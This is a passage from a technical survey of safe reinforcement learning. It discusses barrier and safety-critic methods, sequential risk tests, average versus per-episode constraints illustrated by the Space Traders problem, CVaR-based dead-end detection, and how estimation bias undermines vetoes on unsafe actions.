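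This comparison leaves out the two million episodes of barrier learning, so it doesn't show that the whole process was faster. The robot with the barrier also kept further from the obstacle than the ordinary robot. A likely reason is that each table entry covered a range of positions, so a collision from one position blocked the action for the whole range.

### When every action carries some risk

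A zero-tolerance barrier table fails when every action carries some risk. If every action on a busy street has at least a one-in-a-million chance of harm, every correct entry in the table is −∞, so the table can't distinguish a 50 per cent risk from a one-in-a-million risk. It may be useful early on, because the agent discovers common dangers first, but it blocks more and more actions as the agent gains experience.

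Castellano and colleagues also consider a limit on the number of harmful events in a run. With a limit of three, the agent adds its remaining budget to the state, as in the toll example, and learns a new barrier against the budget falling below 0. This suits a robot that can survive a few bumps. But the limit must hold with certainty, so the method doesn't help on the busy street, where a long enough run always has some chance of a fourth accident.

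A barrier can also block every action by mistake. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) replaces the table with a neural network for problems with deterministic outcomes, labeling unsafe actions 1 and safe ones 0. An action from a harmless state gets the lowest label among the next state's actions. If every label is 1, this rule gives 1 again for every action, so a network that labels all actions unsafe satisfies the rule exactly.

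A table that starts at 0 can reach this solution only if every action is unsafe, but a network can reach it even when some actions are safe, because it generalises between similar states. If the network wrongly labels one state unsafe, the update passes the error back to the states that lead there. The agent explores only actions that the network labels safe, so it may never collect the data to correct the error.

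Discounting would rule out the false solution, but it makes the labels less accurate. The researchers instead keep a set of known safe examples and train the network to label them 0. In their tests, this helped prevent the collapse. They prove that any other exact solution marks out a region where the agent can stay safe forever. This region may still be too small, because the solution can leave out a separate safe region from which the agent can't reach the marked one.

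### Quick detection and lost safe actions

If the designer accepts some risk, one harmful event is no longer enough to rule out an action. Castellano and colleagues study this in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions. With zero tolerance, the agent drops an action after its first harmful outcome. It never drops a harmless action, and it drops an action with a 10 per cent risk of harm after ten tries on average.

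For a threshold δ above 0, a sequential test keeps a score for each action. The designer chooses a margin m and an error limit q. Every harmful outcome raises the score by log(δ / (δ − m)), and every harmless one lowers it by log((1 − δ + m) / (1 − δ)). The agent drops the action when its score reaches log(1/q).

With δ = 0.1, m = 0.05 and q = 0.05, a harmful outcome adds 0.69, a harmless one subtracts 0.054, and the agent drops the action when the total reaches 3.0. The agent therefore drops an action only after at least five harmful outcomes, and about 13 harmless outcomes cancel one harmful one.

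The test eventually detects every action whose risk is above δ. If an action's risk is δ − m or less, the probability that the agent ever drops it is at most q. This bound does not apply to actions whose risk is between δ − m and δ. The test never classifies an action as safe, so the agent keeps checking.

The expected number of tries needed to catch an unsafe action is at most

[ log(1/q) + log(δ / (δ − m)) ] / D

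where D is the average rise in score per try for an action whose risk is exactly δ. Castellano and colleagues give a smaller bound, 1 + log(1/q) / D, which leaves out how far the last harmful outcome can carry the score past the limit. Their bound can't be right in general, because it approaches a single try as m approaches δ, while an action with a 10 per cent risk takes ten tries on average to cause any harm. The table uses the larger bound, with δ = 0.1.

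| Margin m | Error limit q | Expected tries, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.05 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 179 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 5,245 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 111 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 257 |

With a wide margin, the agent rules out unsafe actions quickly, but only the very safest actions are guaranteed to remain available. With a margin of 0.09, an action with a 2 per cent risk has no such guarantee. A narrow margin extends the guarantee to nearly all acceptable actions, but the agent has to take unsafe ones thousands of times before ruling them out.

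A simulation with 1,000 actions, whose risks ranged evenly from 0 to 20 per cent, showed the same trade-off. With a higher q, the agent took unsafe actions less often but also ruled out more safe ones. The test covers only harm that follows immediately. In a table with many states, an entry also depends on estimates for later states, which change as the agent learns.

### Learning about harm without causing it

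A designer can reduce real harm by giving the agent some knowledge of safety before it starts the task. The three approaches below need different things in advance.

| Source of safety knowledge | What the designer needs | Harm while learning the task |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | a simulator with similar dynamics | possible where the simulation misleads |
| Safe demonstrations | recordings of safe behaviour | possible, because the agent still explores |
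| A known safe policy | a varied policy that stays safe | none if the policy really is safe |

ViGIS learns its safety table in simulation, and Srinivasan and colleagues pre-train their safety critic. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) tests whether an agent can use what it has learned about safety in new places. The agent first spent 4,000 episodes in a 10 × 10 grid where hitting a moving obstacle did no real damage. The researchers marked the states from which it had hit the obstacle within two steps, then trained a classifier to recognise them from the distance to the obstacle and the direction each was moving.

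The agent then learned to reach a goal in three new 15 × 15 grids. Whenever the classifier signaled danger, a hand-written policy took over and moved the agent out of the obstacle's path or kept it still. Entezami and colleagues report significantly fewer collisions than with ordinary exploration.

The classifier was right 92 per cent of the time when the agent had trained with Q-learning. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed dangers and false alarms, was 0.83. The method assumes that obstacles move in much the same way in the new grids and that the designer can write a safe policy. If the simulation leaves out a hazard, the agent gets no warning of it.

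### Learning from safe demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, train an agent using the task reward and 40 recordings of a person doing the task safely, with no cost signal. A neural network estimates the probability p(s) that a state s comes from the recordings. The agent learns from the task reward in familiar states and mostly from a penalty of log p(s) in unfamiliar ones. This penalty is −4.6 when p(s) is 0.01. The method also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a similar state from the recordings.

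This method uses a single value estimate for both reward and safety, as a penalised reward does. It treats unfamiliar states as dangerous, although some may be safe. The demonstrations replace the cost signal but not the harmful experience, because the agent still explores during training and can cause harm.

Papadopoulos and Vouros compared the method with unconstrained soft actor-critic on four Safety Gymnasium tasks. The table gives averages over three training runs. The human demonstrator's cost was always 0.

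| Task | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, new method | Reward, human | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 | 49 | 34 |
| PointCircle2 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 | 392 | 29 |
| CarButton1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 | 299 | 70 |
| CarPush2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 | 245 | 57 |

Costs fell by 30 to 92 per cent but stayed well above the demonstrator's cost of zero, and on three of the tasks the agent also earned less reward than the demonstrator. On PointCircle2, an earlier method that infers the constraints from the same recordings had a cost of only 5 and earned almost the same reward.

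More recordings didn't reliably help. On PointGoal1, Papadopoulos and Vouros found that 160 recordings doubled the reward at the same average cost, but 320 raised the cost from 34 to 44. They suspect that the demonstrator's habits changed between recording sessions, so the agent saw different actions in nearly identical situations. Removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost to 45.

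### Staying within reach of a safe policy

Lim and colleagues aim to avoid all harm during training. Their agent collects all its experience with a fixed policy that they assume never leaves a known set of safe states. This policy can perform poorly at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to discover improvements.

An agent trained this way never sees harm, so its task values contain no warning about actions the safe policy avoids. A neural network may give such an action a high value by mistake, and the maximum in the ordinary Q-learning update then spreads the error to earlier states. Lim and colleagues replace the maximum with an average weighted towards the safe policy π_b:

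Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γκ log Σ_b π_b(b | s′) exp(Q(s′,b)/κ) − Q(s,a) ]

The constant κ sets how closely the agent keeps to the safe policy. In this formula, π_b includes a small smoothing term that gives every action some probability, but the agent doesn't use the smoothed policy to collect data.

Suppose the safe policy takes a familiar action worth 5 with probability 0.99. Smoothing gives the remaining 0.01 to an untested action, whose value the network wrongly estimates at 10. Ordinary Q-learning would use 10 as the next state's value, whereas the new update uses 5.9 with κ = 1 and 5.1 with κ = 10.

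After training, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to π_b(a | s) exp(Q(s,a)/κ). In the example, it takes the untested action 60 per cent of the time with κ = 1 and 1.6 per cent with κ = 10. Safe training doesn't guarantee a safe final policy, because a large enough error in an action's task value can outweigh the low probability the safe policy gives that action.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid with holes, using a safe policy that never chose an action leading into a hole. Over five training runs, their agent learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning with the same safe policy, and both eventually outperformed that policy.

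They also tested it on CartPole, where they counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. For one group of tests, they trained a network to imitate a standard feedback controller and added randomness to its actions. When the agent had only two actions, left and right, it reached the best possible performance, while most other methods failed or were unstable. Near the maximum return, it also had the lowest share of unsafe episodes in almost every setting.

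The results were much worse when the agent could apply any amount of force and the researchers had to estimate the safe policy from recordings. The agent was too cautious and earned little reward, and its value estimates were no longer accurate. Lim and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated policy. That policy can also give some probability to actions outside the safe data, so they trained the agent on the recordings alone instead of letting the policy collect new experience.

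## Behaviour in stochastic environments

A safety table needs more experience when outcomes are random. Even with enough experience to know the exact risk of every action, an agent may still choose the wrong combination of actions, because a limit on average harm applies across all episodes, including those that went differently from the current one.

### Limits on the average and limits on each episode

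A designer can apply a safety limit to the average over many episodes or to each episode separately. Suppose R is the list of task and safety totals from one episode, and f turns such a list into a single score, which is very low if the safety total misses its threshold. The two criteria are:

- average criterion: f(E[R])
- per-episode criterion: E[f(R)]

The average criterion averages the totals across episodes and then applies the scoring function f, while the per-episode criterion applies f to each episode's totals and then averages the scores. The two agree if f is a weighted sum but can differ if f contains a threshold. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends the average criterion when someone will use the same policy many times and cares mainly about its overall results. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*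 (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) uses medical treatment as an example where the per-episode criterion is appropriate, since each patient cares only about their own outcome.

*The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2021) shows that the two criteria can require different behaviour. Its example has two objectives, which can stand for safety and the task. The first step gives a safety score of 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then picks one of five actions, A to E, each with a different balance of safety and task reward. The threshold for the total safety score is 4.4.

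| Requirement | Best behaviour | Average safety score | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode reaches 4.4 | E after a 1, A after a 3 | 4.6 | 5 |
| The average reaches 4.4, without random choices | always C | 4.5 | 6 |
| The average reaches 4.4, with random choices | A or D, equally often | 4.4 | 7.5 |

Action C adds 2.5 to the safety score, so an agent that always takes it ends with 3.5 or 5.5. Half of its episodes miss the threshold, although its average score meets it.

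For the per-episode criterion, the agent can include its score so far in the state, like the driver's remaining toll budget. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) similarly extend the Bellman equation to include the time and the reward so far, and give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy when f is smooth. Their guarantee doesn't cover a hard threshold, because it is not smooth.

For the average criterion without random choices, Vamplew and colleagues replace the actual score so far with the expected score. The first step then always counts as 2, and the agent takes C regardless of the score it received. In their tests, the agent learned this behaviour in 19 of 20 training runs.

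They also suggest a third aim, getting the best average while limiting the variation between episodes. For example, a fishing company may care mostly about its average catch, but very large catches cause storage problems and very small ones disappoint customers.

### The Space Traders problem

Keeping a total of expected rewards is no longer enough when the states the agent reaches also depend on chance. Vamplew and colleagues demonstrate this with a small problem, Space Traders, in which a ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. The ship has three options on each leg. Pirates may stop it on the direct route, the indirect route is slower but always safe, and the teleporter is instant but fails more often than the direct route. Any failure ends the trip.

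| Leg | Action | Probability of success | Time if successful | Time if not | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 1 | 12 | – | 12 |
| A to B | Direct | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| A to B | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | Indirect | 1 | 10 | – | 10 |
| B to A | Direct | 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| B to A | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent receives a success reward of 1 when it gets home and a separate penalty equal to the time taken. The designer wants the fastest policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.88, so the probability of harm can be at most 0.12. This limit applies to the average over many trips. Each trip either succeeds or fails, so applying the limit to every trip would allow only the indirect route on both legs.

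There are nine policies that make no random choices.

| Outward leg | Return leg | Probability of success | Average time | Meets 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 1 | 22 | yes |
| Indirect | Direct | 0.9 | 19.9 | yes |
| Indirect | Teleport | 0.85 | 12 | no |
| Direct | Indirect | 0.9 | 14.5 | yes |
| Direct | Direct | 0.81 | 12.61 | no |
| Direct | Teleport | 0.765 | 5.5 | no |
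| Teleport | Indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 | no |
| Teleport | Direct | 0.765 | 6.715 | no |
| Teleport | Teleport | 0.7225 | 0 | no |

Direct then Indirect is the best of the three acceptable policies. Its average time is 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5, because only nine trips in ten begin the return leg. Indirect then Direct is just as likely to succeed but takes 12 + 7.9 = 19.9 on average. Its successful trips are also slower, taking 20 instead of 16.

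### Why the agent picks the slower policy

An agent that uses thresholded lexicographic ordering, with the total of expected rewards added to its state, usually learns Indirect then Direct. The reason becomes clear from the choice at B:

1. Every ship that reaches B has a success reward of 0 so far, whichever route it took.
2. From B, the probabilities of success are 1 for Indirect, 0.9 for Direct and 0.85 for Teleport. The threshold rules out Teleport.
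3. Direct is faster than Indirect, so the agent always takes Direct at B.
4. At A, the agent can therefore choose only between Indirect then Direct (0.9), Direct then Direct (0.81) and Teleport then Direct (0.765). Only the first meets the threshold.

The mistake is in step 3. Of 100 ships that leave A by the direct route, 10 fail before reaching B. The limit allows 12 failures in total, so only 2 of the remaining 90 ships may fail on the way back, a risk of about 2.2 per cent each. The direct return route's 10 per cent risk is far too high. But if all 100 ships take the indirect route out, none fail before reaching B, so a 10 per cent risk on the way back is acceptable.

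To choose correctly at B, the agent must therefore consider the trips that never reached B. The table's row for B covers only what happens from B onwards, and the success reward so far is 0 in either case. Ding and colleagues trace this difficulty back to 2007 work on planning by Daniel Bryce and others. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first reported it for Q-learning and noted that the agent may settle on a policy even when another policy does better on one objective and at least as well on the rest.

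A veto based on a minimum-cost safety table fails differently, because the table's predicted costs assume that the ship travels safely after the current leg. Direct has a predicted cost of 0.1 on each leg, so a threshold of 0.12 allows it both times. With a masked task table, the agent takes Direct both ways, because the average time of 12.61 is shorter than 19.9. The agent's probability of failure is then 0.19, well over the limit.

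*AETDICE* (2026) gives an example with three actions. One favours the first objective and another favours the second. Under a nonlinear average criterion, the best policy takes each of these two half the time, while the third action is best under the per-episode criterion. The agent can't find the even mixture by scoring each action separately, because the value of one action depends on how often the agent takes the others.

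### Why a fixed penalty does not help

No fixed penalty for failure makes Direct then Indirect the best policy. If the agent loses λ points for a failure and 1 point per unit of time, the relevant scores are:

- Indirect then Indirect: −22
- Direct then Indirect: −14.5 − 0.1λ
- Teleport then Indirect: −8.5 − 0.15λ

Direct then Indirect is never the best policy, because it beats the safest policy only if λ is below 75 and beats Teleport then Indirect only if λ is above 120. The best policy is Teleport on both legs when λ is between 0 and about 67, Teleport then Indirect from there to 90, and Indirect on both legs from 90 upward.

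If random choices are acceptable, there is a better policy than the target. Suppose the ship takes the indirect route out on 20 per cent of trips and teleports out on the other 80 per cent, and always takes the indirect route back. The results are

probability of success = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.88

average time = 0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 8.5 = 11.2

This mixture meets the limit exactly on average and is 3.3 units faster than Direct then Indirect. At λ = 90 it ties with both policies it combines, as the mixed policy did on the journey with two routes. As on that journey, some trips exceed the limit, and here four in five do, with a 15 per cent risk. Ding and colleagues consider only policies without random choices.

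### Attempts to repair the choice

Ding and colleagues tested three changes to the learning method, running training 20 times for each, with 20,000 trips per run. The learning rate was either constant at 0.01 or fell steadily to 0. The table shows how many runs ended with the correct policy. The last column shows results for altered versions of the problem, using the falling rate.

| Method | Constant rate | Falling rate | Altered problem |
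|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1 | 0 | – |
| Redesigned reward | 10 | 20 | 0 with an extra state |
| Global statistics | 15 | 20 | 0 with different travel times |
| Choosing a whole policy | 14 | 20 | 20 with an extra state, 19 with different times |

The redesigned reward gives −1 instead of 0 on the success objective when a trip fails. The direct outward route then has an expected success reward of −0.1, which stays in the agent's total when it reaches B. The researchers adjusted the threshold to 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) = 0.76. From B, Indirect now gives −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 and Direct gives −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7. Only Indirect meets the threshold, so the agent correctly takes it.

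This works only because the penalty arrives immediately. The first altered problem adds a state that delays the failure on the direct outward route. The expected total at B is 0 again, and all 20 training runs with the falling rate ended with Indirect then Direct. A designer would therefore have to fit the reward to each problem's structure.

The second method keeps statistics on all trips, including those that miss the current state. If p is the probability that a trip reaches state s, the agent estimates the overall value of an action as

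p × (average total of trips that reach s and take the action) + (1 − p) × (average total of trips that miss s)

After a direct outward route, p is 0.9 at B. Returning directly gives an overall probability of success of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81, which is too low, while returning indirectly gives 0.9.

The second altered problem changes the travel times so that Indirect then Direct becomes the best policy, with an average time of 15.5, compared with 18.7 for Direct then Indirect. A ship that follows this policy always reaches B, so p should be 1. But the agent also counts its exploratory trips, some of which fail on the way out. If more than 2.2 per cent of the trips fail before B, p × 0.9 falls below 0.88, and the agent wrongly rejects the direct return. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022), a thesis that led to this work, also tried collecting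 the statistics in a separate phase without exploration, but this didn't solve the problem.

In the third method, the agent picks one of the nine policies before it leaves A and follows it for the whole trip, so it makes no separate choice at B. It learns the average result of each policy directly. The method was nearly always correct with the falling learning rate, but the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 4 actions and 100 states, there are about 10⁶⁰ policies.

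Ding and colleagues also discuss K-learning, a 2024 method by M. Vincent that bases each choice on the whole episode so far. It finds the right policy in most training runs on these problems, but storing it as a table takes memory that grows exponentially with the number of states. Ding and colleagues recommend looking at policy-gradient methods, like those Tercan and Prabhu tried on their mazes.

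### Noise near a threshold

The two learning rates give different results because of a separate problem. Small errors in the estimates can move an action across the threshold. The direct return succeeds with a probability of 0.9, only 0.02 above the threshold. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, its estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 0.021. Three failures in a row lower the estimate from 0.9 to 0.873, so the agent temporarily rejects an acceptable action.

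With the constant rate, the original method ended with Indirect then Direct in 13 of the 20 training runs, Indirect on both legs in 4, Indirect then Teleport in 2, and the correct policy in 1. With the falling rate, all 20 runs ended with Indirect then Direct, so the single correct result under the constant rate was due to chance.

Choosing a whole policy isolates the effect of noise, because the agent no longer makes a separate choice at B. With the constant rate, the agent was correct in 14 training runs on the original problem, 13 with different travel times and 10 with an extra state. In one run on the original problem, the agent twice rated Direct on both legs as the best policy after a few lucky successes, although that policy succeeds only 81 per cent of the time.

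An ordinary Q-learning agent is less sensitive to errors in its value estimates. If an error of 0.03 in one estimate makes a worse action look better, that action is worse by at most 0.03. With a threshold, the loss can be much larger than the error. If the estimate for Teleport then Indirect rises from 0.85 to 0.88, that policy looks acceptable and much faster than the others. An agent that switches to it from Direct then Indirect raises its risk of failure from 10 to 15 per cent.

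Like a mistaken veto, an error late in training may become permanent. In one of Vamplew and colleagues' training runs, the agent strongly preferred the direct route for the return leg from about trip 12,000 onward. At about trip 13,500, its estimate for that action fell below the threshold. The agent was hardly exploring by then, so it didn't try the action often enough to correct the estimate, and its final policy took the indirect route on both legs.

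Changes in the preferred return route at B can also distort the values at A. After each change, the entries for the outward routes begin to move towards new values, and for a while they may reflect a mixture of two policies. Ding and colleagues expect such problems to be worse with neural networks, which add their own errors.

### What an average cost hides

So far, the harm has been a single event that either happens or doesn't. If harm can vary in severity, two actions with the same predicted harm may carry very different dangers. Suppose one action always causes damage of 1, while another causes damage of 100 one time in 100 and otherwise none. Both have an entry of 1 in the safety table. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes a similar problem with average returns, where frequent small gains can hide a rare disaster.

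A distributional safety estimate predicts the whole range of possible costs and how likely each is. The designer can then limit the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost in the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 0.05, the CVaR of the first action is 1. The worst 5 per cent of the second action's outcomes include all the disasters, so its CVaR is

0.01 × 100 / 0.05 = 20

With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. Smaller values of α give more weight to rare disasters, but the agent needs more data to estimate the CVaR.

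*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) applies CVaR to Fatemi and colleagues' method for finding dead ends. The cap on an action's probability becomes 1 minus the CVaR of its cost, and is never higher than the original. If an action causes harm with probability p and costs are 0 or 1, its CVaR is p/α, up to a maximum of 1. With α = 0.1, an action with a 5 per cent risk has a CVaR of 0.5, and its cap falls from 0.95 to 0.5.

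The first comparison of the two methods used Life-Gate, the grid with a region of dead ends. Across 10,000 trips with two poor policies, the new method gave a warning 3 steps earlier on average. However, its warning threshold was a CVaR of 0.5 with α = 0.1, which corresponds to a 5 per cent risk if the estimates are exact, while the original method's threshold was 15 per cent. Both thresholds were chosen to keep false alarms low, but a stricter threshold would give earlier warnings even without a distribution.

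In the records of 6,188 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 836 of whom died, the new method warned of danger about 10 hours earlier on average than the original one. It also raised its first warning earlier for patients who survived, so some of the extra time again reflects greater caution.

A fairer comparison covers all possible warning thresholds, so the table gives the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5. The conservative penalty changes training to limit overestimates of a treatment's benefit when the records contain little evidence about it.

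| Estimate | Without conservative penalty | With conservative penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Whole distribution | 0.774 | 0.791 |

The two changes helped about equally, and using both helped only slightly more. The gain from the distribution can't come from CVaR itself, because the only outcomes were survival and death. An exact CVaR would follow directly from the probability of death and could not rank patients any better. The distributional networks probably learned more accurate estimates from the same records. Killian and colleagues list the restriction to two final outcomes as a limitation, and it is not yet known how well the method works where harm varies in severity.

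Ding and colleagues suggest that distributional learning might also help with both problems in Space Traders. It could help an agent judge how noisy an estimate is, but it wouldn't by itself correct the choice at B. The direct return from B succeeds 90 per cent of the time whichever way the ship came, so even the full distribution leaves out the ships lost before reaching B.

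## Behaviour in large environments

Tables become impractical when a state consists of many continuous measurements. One standard simulated walking robot has a state of 17 numbers. If a designer divides each into only ten ranges, the safety table needs 10¹⁷ rows, and the robot will never visit most of the states they represent. A neural network avoids this problem by estimating the values of unfamiliar states from those of similar ones.

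### What changes when a network replaces the table

Updating a table changes one entry, but a network's estimates all depend on the same adjustable weights, so correcting one shifts others too. Suppose a robot slips on a wet floor and the update raises the predicted harm of walking there by 0.1. If 80 per cent of that change carries over to dry floors, their predicted harm rises by 0.08. With a threshold of 0.05, the veto may now stop the robot from walking on dry floors, where it has never slipped. More dangerously, thousands of harmless steps on dry floors can pull the estimate for wet floors back down.

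This gets worse as the agent improves, because it has fewer accidents and its recent experience is mostly safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) therefore store harmful and harmless experience separately and take 80 per cent of each training batch from the harmful store, however rare accidents become.

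The guarantees for exact tables no longer apply. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof requires a separate entry for every state-action pair, and the safety proofs for vetoes assume that the predicted costs are correct.

When actions are continuous, the agent can't compare every entry in a table row. It can instead check a sample of actions, train a second policy to find actions with low predicted cost, or use the slope of the critic's estimate to adjust an action. Sampling becomes harder as the number of joints in a robot grows. If every joint has to move within the correct half of its range, a random action is acceptable half the time for a robot with one joint, but about once in 540 million tries for a robot with 29.

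### SQRL: learning safety on an easier task

Srinivasan and colleagues used sampling in SQRL, their 2020 method for masking actions with a safety critic. The agent first trains the critic while learning an easier version of its task in a setting where failures are acceptable. It then learns the real task with the critic masking actions.

The critic predicts the discounted probability of failure under the masked policy, so that reckless behaviour in early training data doesn't make careful actions look dangerous. During pre-training, the agent picks actions whose predicted risk is just below the threshold, which helps the critic learn where the boundary lies.

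On the real task, the agent draws several candidate actions at each step, discards those whose predicted risk exceeds the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. SQRL also penalizes the policy for proposing risky actions, using a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the penalty.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below the threshold ε throughout training on the real task, under four assumptions:

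1. The critic's predictions are exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
2. Any transition into failure that is possible at all has a probability above ε.
3. The pre-training data covers every state and action that the agent meets later.
4. Every safe state has an action that might lead to another safe state.

The second assumption excludes rare accidents, because at the usual threshold of 0.1, every action that can cause immediate failure must do so more than 10 per cent of the time. The fourth assumption is too weak for the proof, which requires an acceptable action in every state the agent can reach. If every action in some state has a 50 per cent chance of causing failure, each might also lead to safety, so the assumption holds, but no action is acceptable at that threshold.

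Srinivasan and colleagues state that they do not make these assumptions in their experiments. Their critic's training targets also use actions from the unmasked policy, because the critic was too pessimistic at first and rejected most safe actions. The critic's discount factor is usually only 0.7, so an action passes the threshold of 0.1 even if it makes failure certain seven steps later.

SQRL was tested on three simulated tasks. The baselines were soft actor-critic without a safety critic, Constrained Policy Optimization, two methods that plan for poor returns, and a version of Geibel and Wysotzki's risk penalty. All of them had the same pre-training.

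| Task | Failures with SQRL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal beyond two lava pits | about 1% | all methods learned the task, but only SQRL was safe while learning |
| Four-legged robot speeds up from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second | about 5% | soft actor-critic fell about three times as often |
| Hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a cube | fewest drops of any method | soft actor-critic did the task better but dropped the cube more |

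In the lava task, the threshold controlled how much risk the agent took. At 0.05 the agent went round both pits, and at 0.2 it took the narrow bridge between them. On the cube task, the critic could be too cautious, which reduced drops but also lowered performance.

### Recovery RL: a second policy for dangerous situations

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a task policy that learns only from reward and a separate recovery policy that learns to choose actions with low predicted risk. When the safety critic's risk estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The agent still credits the result to the proposed action, which can cause action aliasing.

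Before the agent starts the task, the critic and recovery policy learn from recorded examples of violations. A person can produce these under controlled conditions, for example by steering a robot into a wall at low speed. The recordings don't have to show the task. Both networks continue to learn during the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five methods that combined reward and safety in a single objective. The six simulated tasks included navigating from images and extracting a block without toppling its neighbours. Recovery RL's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method in simulation, and three times better on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images.

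This measure combines successes and violations, so it doesn't show how often the robot failed. In the 2023 Safety Gym tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, Recovery RL's violation rate ranged from 0 to 22 per cent. The method protects the agent only if the critic is accurate and the recovery policy reduces the danger. Neither is certain in a state unlike those in the recordings.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

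Taking a minimum over uncertain costs makes a state look safer than it is. Suppose a state has four actions, each with a true cost of 0.10, and the errors in the network's estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the four is usually one with a negative error. Its expected value is

0.10 − 1.03 × 0.05 ≈ 0.049

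where 1.03 is how many standard deviations the lowest of four normal errors falls below zero on average. The bias grows with the number of actions.

| Equally dangerous actions | Expected lowest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.023 |
| 100 | −0.025 |

The minimum-cost update uses this lowest estimate as the value of the next state, which passes the error back to earlier actions. If the preceding state also has four equally dangerous actions with new errors of the same size, taking the minimum there subtracts another 0.05, and there no longer appears to be any danger. In a table, the errors shrink as experience accumulates and the learning rate falls, but they can persist in a network because it may be unable to fit every state at once.

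The veto has the same problem. With a threshold of 0.05, it should block all four actions, but each has a 16 per cent chance of getting an estimate low enough to pass. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about one half. For a similar reason, Fatemi and colleagues used a median instead of the best estimate in their intensive-care study.

A critic for a particular policy doesn't take an explicit minimum, but the bias can return if the policy learns to choose actions with low predicted cost. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in simulated robots with a speed limit. An agent with a single cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier exceeded the limit on three of the four robots, which the paper attributes to underestimated costs.

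A common remedy is to train two critics and use the higher of their cost estimates for each action. In the example with four actions, this raises the expected minimum from 0.049 to about 0.086 if the two critics' errors are independent. Critics trained on the same data often have similar errors, so the improvement may be smaller in practice.

### Deliberately high estimates

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train the critic to overestimate risk. Besides fitting the usual targets, training raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers those for actions in the recorded data. In a table, fitting one round of targets T(s,a) with this extra term would give

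Q_safe(s,a) = T(s,a) + w [ π(a | s) / π_D(a | s) − 1 ]

Here π_D(a | s) is the share of the data from state s in which the agent took action a, and w sets the strength of the extra term. The increase is largest for actions that have high probability under the policy but are rare in the data.

Suppose the policy chooses between two actions equally often, but one of them makes up 10 per cent of the data. With w = 0.01, the estimate for that action rises by 0.04, while the estimate for the other falls by about 0.004. The average over the policy's choices rises by about 0.018. The method therefore overestimates the policy's risk on average, but it can underestimate the risk of individual actions.

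This can also make the agent avoid actions that are safe enough. If the rarely tried action has a true risk of 0.03, its estimated risk becomes 0.07, and a veto threshold of 0.05 blocks it. Like other mistaken vetoes, this one can persist.

The agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimate, even if none meets the threshold. Choosing the lowest of so many brings back some of the bias that the high estimates should correct. The effect is smaller than in the table above if the network makes similar errors for similar actions.

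The threshold changes after each round of training. If d is the limit on the probability of failure per episode and F is the failure rate in the last round, the threshold is

(1 − γ)(d − F)

With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.10 and a recent failure rate of 0.06, the threshold is only 0.0004. If the failure rate rises above the limit, the threshold becomes negative. No action with a realistic risk estimate can then pass, so the agent takes the least risky action it has drawn.

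Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure rate after each policy update is at most

d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2k) γA/(1 − γ)²

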